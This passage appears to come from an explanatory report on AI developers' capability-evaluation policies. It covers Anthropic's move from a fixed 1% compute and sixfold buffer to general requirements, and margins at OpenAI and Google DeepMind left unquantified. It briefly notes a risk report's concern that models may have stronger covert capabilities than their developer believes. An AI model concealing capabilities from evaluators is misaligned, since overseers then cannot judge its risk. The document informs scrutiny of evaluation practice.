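Anthropic's policy once specified 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these numbers with general requirements to match the effort expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would affect a model's performance. Anthropic explained that specific methods could become outdated and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer size.

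The fixed numbers had a weakness. If the buffer is read as a multiple of training compute, several of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied could each have used it up on some benchmarks. But outsiders can check whether a company has followed its own rule much more easily when the rule sets a number than when it states a general requirement.

The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as the latest in December, has no numerical buffer. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and says that independent bodies should ideally judge whether these arguments are adequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities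 than the company believes.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also describe their margins without saying how large they are. Outsiders can't tell from the companies' policies whether these margins would cover an error like the sevenfold one AISI found when it raised its token limit.
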